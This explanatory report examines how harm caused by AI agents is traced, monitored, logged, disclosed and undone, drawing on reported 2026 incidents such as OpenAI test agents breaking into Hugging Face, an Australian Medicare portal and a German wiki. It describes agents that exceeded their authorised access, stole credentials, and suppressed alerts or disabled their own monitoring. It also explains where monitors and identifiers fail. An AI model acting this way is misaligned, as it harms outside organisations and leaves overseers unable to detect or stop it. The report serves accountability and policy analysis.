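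Agents may still make the problem worse. If recruiters at each company make the final decision, as Workday says they do, their different tastes keep hiring decisions partly independent even when the software is the same. An agent that also interviews and decides removes that variety. In the example of ten employers, this would move the market from the middle row of the table towards the bottom one.

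But a shared model is also much easier to test than thousands of recruiters. Bone and colleagues gave each model 121,600 paired choices, and the final run took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. They could change only an applicant's age, which no employer can do with real people. A developer that found a bias this way could correct it for every customer at once. Such a test would have to use the same model and instructions as the employers' agents, which outsiders seldom know.

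## Tracing, reporting and reversing what agents did

When an agent causes harm, someone has to work out which agent did it and why, tell the people affected, and undo what they can. Several AI companies had to do this in 2026, mostly for agents they were still training or testing. The work often took weeks or months.

### Split records

Suppose a small company's agent pays the same invoice twice. Nobody with only one party's information can explain the error. The bank has a record of two valid payments. The user remembers asking the agent to pay everything due that day. The deployer's records show that the bank's reply to the first payment came late, so the agent tried again. The model's developer may know that the model tends to repeat a request when a reply is slow, but has never heard of this company.

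An agent can start other agents, called sub-agents, and give them work. It might assign a payment to one sub-agent, hear nothing and assign it to another, so that the payment is made twice even though each sub-agent did as it was told. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that each sub-agent is another thing that can malfunction or be attacked, and that investigators had no methods for determining when an agent had created one. Stopping the original agent may not stop the others. If an agent starts three sub-agents and each of those starts three more, switching off the first agent can leave 12 running.

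The best-documented case of 2026 should have been much easier to trace. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had built the model, was running it and had set its task, so it held records that are normally split among a developer, a deployer and a user.

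Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company went to the police without knowing who was responsible. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some login credentials that had turned up during an investigation of a break-in at OpenAI itself. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were behind both break-ins.

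Other facts about the incident took longer to establish. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July. It now said that the maintainers of one security test had not taken part in OpenAI's deployment, and that an unknown third party had set up some of the outside software involved.

Independent investigators depend on whoever holds the records. METR (2026) examined the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, a period that OpenAI chose. Its remit did not include earlier incidents or OpenAI's own investigation. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

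### From event to disclosure

The table gives the dates for four incidents involving OpenAI's agents. All four happened during training or testing.

| What the agents reached | When | When OpenAI knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 18 June | by 12 August | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September |
| New South Wales government website | June | 29 September | OpenAI told the state after a 48-hour review |
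| Hugging Face | from 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI named its models on 21 July |
| An outside chatbot | 20 September | about 15 minutes later | later in September |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent got into a government portal and retrieved non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. OpenAI emailed the agency about 83 days after the break-in. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives a figure one day higher because it counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.

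The flaw stayed open for longer than that, until the agency took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents the minister released to parliament. OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident in its records and another 29 to report it. The agency took the remaining five days. Nobody there read the email for almost 36 hours because OpenAI had sent it to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Anyone else who found the flaw during those 88 days could have used it too.

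OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agency confirmed the flaw within four days of reading the email, including a weekend, but it had OpenAI's description to work from, and OpenAI was reviewing many other incidents at the time. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations.

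These cases probably understate how long discovery usually takes, because the incidents that are hardest to notice are found last. The New South Wales break-in took at least 91 days to find, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) cites a *Guardian* report attributing the delay to the volume of data OpenAI had to review. As the review continues, the average delay among known cases is likely to rise.

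Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models broke into real systems during pre-release tests. Chan and colleagues focused on agents already in use, because the scope and severity of agents' effects may not be apparent during development. The 2026 incidents show that agents can affect outsiders even before release. The incidents are weaker evidence about released agents, because the agent in the Medicare case lacked the safeguards that public models normally have.

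### Marking the agent

Chan and colleagues proposed three kinds of measure for seeing what agents do: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An agent identifier marks an action as involving an AI agent and, in some forms, shows which agent. It could be a watermark on an image or a short line of text sent with a request to a website. Its designers have to decide which actions carry it, who can see it and how specific it is. For example, a bank may need to know which agent ordered a transfer, while someone chatting online may only want to know that the other party isn't human.

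The identifier can also lead to an "agent card" with details of the underlying model, the agent's permissions and the people responsible for it. If several people complain to a regulator about a financial scam and the payment records include an agent's identifier, the regulator can look up the card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. The card can also record whether a user or another agent started the agent, which would let an investigator follow a chain of sub-agents back to a person.

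Hugging Face already knew it was dealing with agents, so an identifier that marked them only as agents would not have helped. One that named OpenAI could have saved more than a week. But deployers attach identifiers to the actions they expect, and these agents reached the internet in ways OpenAI had not authorised, so they might well have carried no identifier.

Identifiers are a weak defence against deliberate misuse. Criminals have a reason to remove them, and Chan and colleagues concede that watermarks may be easy to strip. A website could refuse unmarked agents, but it would first have to tell them apart from people.

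Marks on agents' actions are more useful when the agents' owners have nothing to hide. Counting marked actions could show how much banks or government offices rely on agents. If every rejected job application carried a mark identifying the model involved, researchers could pool rejections by model instead of by employer, which they need to do to detect a small bias.

### Watching as it happens

Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as it takes them and stepping in when something looks wrong. A program usually has to do the checking because people are too slow. The program doesn't have to store any of the data it checks, which matters to businesses that don't want a deployer to hold their secrets. For instance, a filter on a messaging service can delete a harmful message without keeping a copy.

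Monitoring works best when an action clearly breaks a rule. If an agent has a spending limit of $500, a program can easily stop a payment of $5,000. A monitor can also look at many agents together. One agent that moves money quickly may be harmless, but thousands doing so at once could overload a bank. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing an agent when it gains unusual influence, for instance by making very large transactions or running many sub-agents, until the deployer has checked that the user approves. Banks similarly suspend a card that may be stolen.

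The Hugging Face attack shows that detecting a problem isn't enough to stop it. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. The attack began two weeks later. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

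By 20 September detection was much faster. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes after an agent contacted an outside chatbot, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But nobody stopped the training run for about two and a half hours. If those hours are also counted from the first contact, pausing the run automatically at the alert would have stopped it about 135 minutes sooner, while an instant alert would have saved only about 15 minutes.

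Automatic pauses sometimes stop harmless runs because monitors make mistakes. If a company starts a million runs a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, the pauses will interrupt 100 harmless runs every day. That is probably acceptable in a laboratory, where a run can resume later, but it would be harder to accept in a hospital.

The monitor in September also underrated the severity of some similar cases. In some alerts, it treated the agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that the agent had not reached the outside world, although it had.

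Agents may also interfere with monitoring. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also obtained credentials for one of OpenAI's monitoring tools. A monitor therefore needs to run where the agent can't access it.

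Even a perfectly protected monitor can only act on problems it can recognise at the time. It can catch an intruder's agent, or an over-trusted agent that is about to delete a live database. It can't do much about a slightly biased hiring agent, because no single rejection breaks a rule.

### Keeping the record

An activity log is a stored record of what an agent received and did. It can be a brief summary or a full account that includes the tools the agent used, the contents of its memory and any changes to the model. OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in only because it still had its records from June when it searched them in August.

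Searching such records can be expensive. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data, which it estimates would take one person 66 million years to read as plain text. Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026) reports that the search uses almost 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than half a million dollars a day.

AI systems screen the records in three rounds before a person reviews what is left. Each round saves human time but can discard genuine incidents. In a hypothetical search of a billion harmless runs, if each round wrongly kept 1% of the runs that reached it, people would have to review only 1,000. But if each round also missed 10% of the real incidents that reached it, the three rounds would lose about 27% of them in total.

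Investigating slow harm requires logs that last longer than the agent. The damage may appear after the agent has stopped, or a user may start a new agent with the old one's memory, so investigators would need to combine both agents' logs. Anthropic keeps traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, which is enough to investigate many attacks. But if a customer's agent did something like the Medicare break-in and nobody noticed for 54 days, the records of the break-in would be gone. Providers keep some business customers' records for even less time. In 2024, Google's "no logging" option kept them for 72 hours.

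The retention period for logs can depend on how late faults tend to appear. For example, if half of all faults surface within a year, and half of the rest in each later year, keeping logs for one year would cover half of the faults and keeping them for three years would cover about 88%.

Agents' actions are also easier to trace when more than one party keeps a log. In September, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the day after the researchers published. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI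 confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Without the wiki's records, the public might not have found out.

### The cost to privacy

A complete log of a personal assistant's activity would show who its owner writes to, what she buys and which doctor she sees. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents act for people in most of their affairs, information about the agents is nearly the same as information about the people. Agent records may also be easier to collect, because an agent's errands all go through one deployer, while a person's leave traces in dozens of shops and offices. A government that obtained such records to investigate fraud could later use them to find its critics.

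One proposal is to collect more data only where the risk is higher, and to limit who sees it. American regulators already do something similar in derivatives markets. They collect identifying details about traders above a certain size so that they can add up one trader's positions across several brokers. To limit access, outsiders might get only summary statistics or records without names, and an investigator who needs names might first have to convince an independent adjudicator. Users could also place their data in a trust, whose representatives would decide who may use it.

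How much privacy people have to give up depends on the kind of harm. To test a hiring model for bias, researchers need the numbers of applicants and selections in each group, but no names. Police investigating who used an agent to rob a particular bank need records that identify the user. Slow damage to individuals is the hardest case because nobody knows in advance whose records will matter. A deployer would have to keep everyone's records for years, which would give thieves more time to steal them.

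These measures mostly depend on a deployer, so they miss people who run a downloaded model themselves. They also miss people who combine services from several companies so that each company sees only a harmless-looking fragment. The websites and services that an agent contacts can still keep logs, as the German wiki did. These may show what the agent did there, but often not who sent it.

### Duties to report

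The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for some other serious harms. The code therefore provides a standard for reporting misaligned behaviour at least when it amounts to a serious breach, although OpenAI said in September that neither it nor the field had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

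The legal duty to report begins only when a developer places a model on the market. OpenAI says an internal research model it never released carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so the law may not have required a report on one of the year's most serious incidents. This gap is considerable because developers test their newest models with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use.

The code's deadlines start when a developer becomes aware of an incident. If a five-day limit had applied in Australia and OpenAI had met it, the Medicare portal would have been exposed for about 64 days instead of 88. Such a deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. It could even discourage companies from looking for incidents, unless the law also requires them to monitor their agents and search their logs.

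OpenAI published its own disclosure framework on 16 September. According to news reports that Australian officials discussed at the time, it aims to publish incidents that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need minor investigation within 12. Cases that affect another organisation go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible. Delaying publication makes sense because a public description of an unfixed flaw could help attackers, but this doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the flaw's owner, who can't fix it without knowing about it. A law could set a short deadline for the private warning and a longer one for the public report.

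The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* cites an Australian report that the government plans to introduce a bill on AI standards by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027. Assistant minister Andrew Charlton said that incident reports must be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had met none of these conditions.

Rules like these work poorly for slow or scattered harm. OpenAI notifies an organisation if a model gets round the organisation's security controls without permission or disrupts its services. Both are events with a date and a victim. A hiring agent that selects 9% of one group and 10% of another, or software that adds $70 to thousands of rents, produces no such event, so a company could comply fully and never file a report. Publishing statistics regularly would suit this kind of harm better. A large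 employer could report its selection rates every year, in addition to reporting incidents.

A pattern of incidents can go unnoticed even when each incident is clear. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 United Nations brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, notes that failures cross company and national borders and that no single organisation or country sees enough of them to identify every emerging pattern. If a new kind of failure happens three times in a year, each time at one of ten companies chosen at random, there is a 72% chance that it strikes three different companies, each of which may dismiss it as a one-off. A body that received all three reports would see the connection.

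The panel makes no recommendations, but it reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity deal with such problems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wants the law to go further and make companies publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. That would let anyone look for patterns, but it could also expose customers' data or unfixed flaws. A confidential archive for regulators and approved researchers might therefore be a better start.

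### What can be undone

Some damage is easy to reverse. Hugging Face made the stolen credentials useless by cancelling them. Downloaded code is harder to undo, because its owner can ask for every copy to be deleted but can't be sure that none remains. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI declined to say whether any showed real people. If any did, taking the images down would not remove the copies that others had saved.

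A backup can restore lost data, but not work done since the backup. PocketOS, the company whose database an agent deleted, would have lost three months of bookings if its hosting provider had not recovered the data. With daily backups, a company loses half a day's work on average in a sudden deletion.

Backups help less when damage builds up slowly. Suppose an agent starts introducing errors into a customer list, and the company notices after 54 days. If it keeps only the last 30 daily backups, all of them contain errors. An older copy would be clean, but restoring it would also erase 54 days of good work. The company could cheaply keep one backup a month for three years as well as the 30 daily ones. That would be 66 copies, compared with nearly 1,100 if it kept every daily backup for three years.

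If a log shows every change the agent made, the company can reverse only those changes and keep everyone else's. Reversing them gets harder over time because people build on the agent's work. For example, a wrong address is easy to correct until someone has mailed a contract to it.

Another precaution is to delay making an action final, as PocketOS's hosting provider now does with deletions. An email program can also hold messages for a few minutes before sending them. A delay helps only if someone is likely to notice the mistake in time, and it is a nuisance when the action is urgent.

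An agent can also make a large change in stages. It might update 100 of 10,000 records, wait a day and continue only if nothing has gone wrong. This limits an error that appears within the day to 1% of the records, but a flaw that takes two years to appear would still reach all of them.

Victims may still get compensation for harm that nobody can undo. The insurer whose agent wrongly refused 800 claims could pay them late with interest, if it kept enough records to identify them. A rejected job applicant is harder to compensate, because nobody knows what her career would have been. Agents should have less freedom to take irreversible actions than reversible ones, even when mistakes are equally likely.

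### Who answers for the harm

Companies will spend less on preventing harm if they expect to avoid paying for it. Suppose a developer could prevent a $1 million loss to outsiders by spending $200,000 on monitoring. If it would certainly have to compensate the victims, monitoring would save it $800,000. If investigators trace only one such loss in ten, the developer expects to pay $100,000 and is better off without the monitoring. To make monitoring worthwhile for the developer, either the penalty has to be larger or the tracing has to be better.

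California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public and of endangering people by testing models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, despite knowing the models were dangerous. The state is suing under its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants a court to impose penalties and order changes, and the Associated Press reports that it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices.

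The state's lawyers deny that "rogue" AI was to blame. They call the incident OpenAI's attack and argue that it was "entirely foreseeable". The missed signals in May and June support that argument, since they gave OpenAI evidence that its agents were getting out. It is less clear that anyone could have foreseen an attack on another company. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be true, but a company can still be negligent when others have the same failing. No court has yet ruled on these arguments.

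The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. The state accuses the company of withholding details of these incidents and of sending investigators little beyond public material and redacted messages. Without those details, nobody outside OpenAI can judge how serious most of the incidents were.

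The suit may lead other companies to conclude that it is safer to disclose less or keep fewer records, because California drew partly on what OpenAI had published. Courts and legislators could counter this by reducing penalties for companies that report promptly, and by presuming that any logs a company destroyed or never kept would have counted against it.

Criminal law may be harder to apply. Australia is examining whether OpenAI committed an offence in the Medicare case, but government sources thought it unlikely. Serious crimes usually require some form of intent, and Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent towards Hugging Face.

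Liability is also simplest to assign for the incidents in testing, because OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* reports that Florida has sued OpenAI on the theory that ChatGPT is a defective product. If courts applied that theory to agents, liability would fall on the developer, as it would under Australia's planned bill. That would give the company best able to change the model a reason to make it safer.

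But the developer of the model in the PocketOS case didn't leave a key that gave access to everything in an unrelated file, and the hosting provider didn't tell the agent to use it. If one party had to pay the victim first and could then recover a share from the others, the victim wouldn't have to reconstruct what happened. The deployer is often the best party to pay first, since it can see all the agent's inputs and outputs and can negotiate contracts with the developer and the tool providers. When someone runs an agent on his own computer, he may be the only party left to pay, and he may not have the money.
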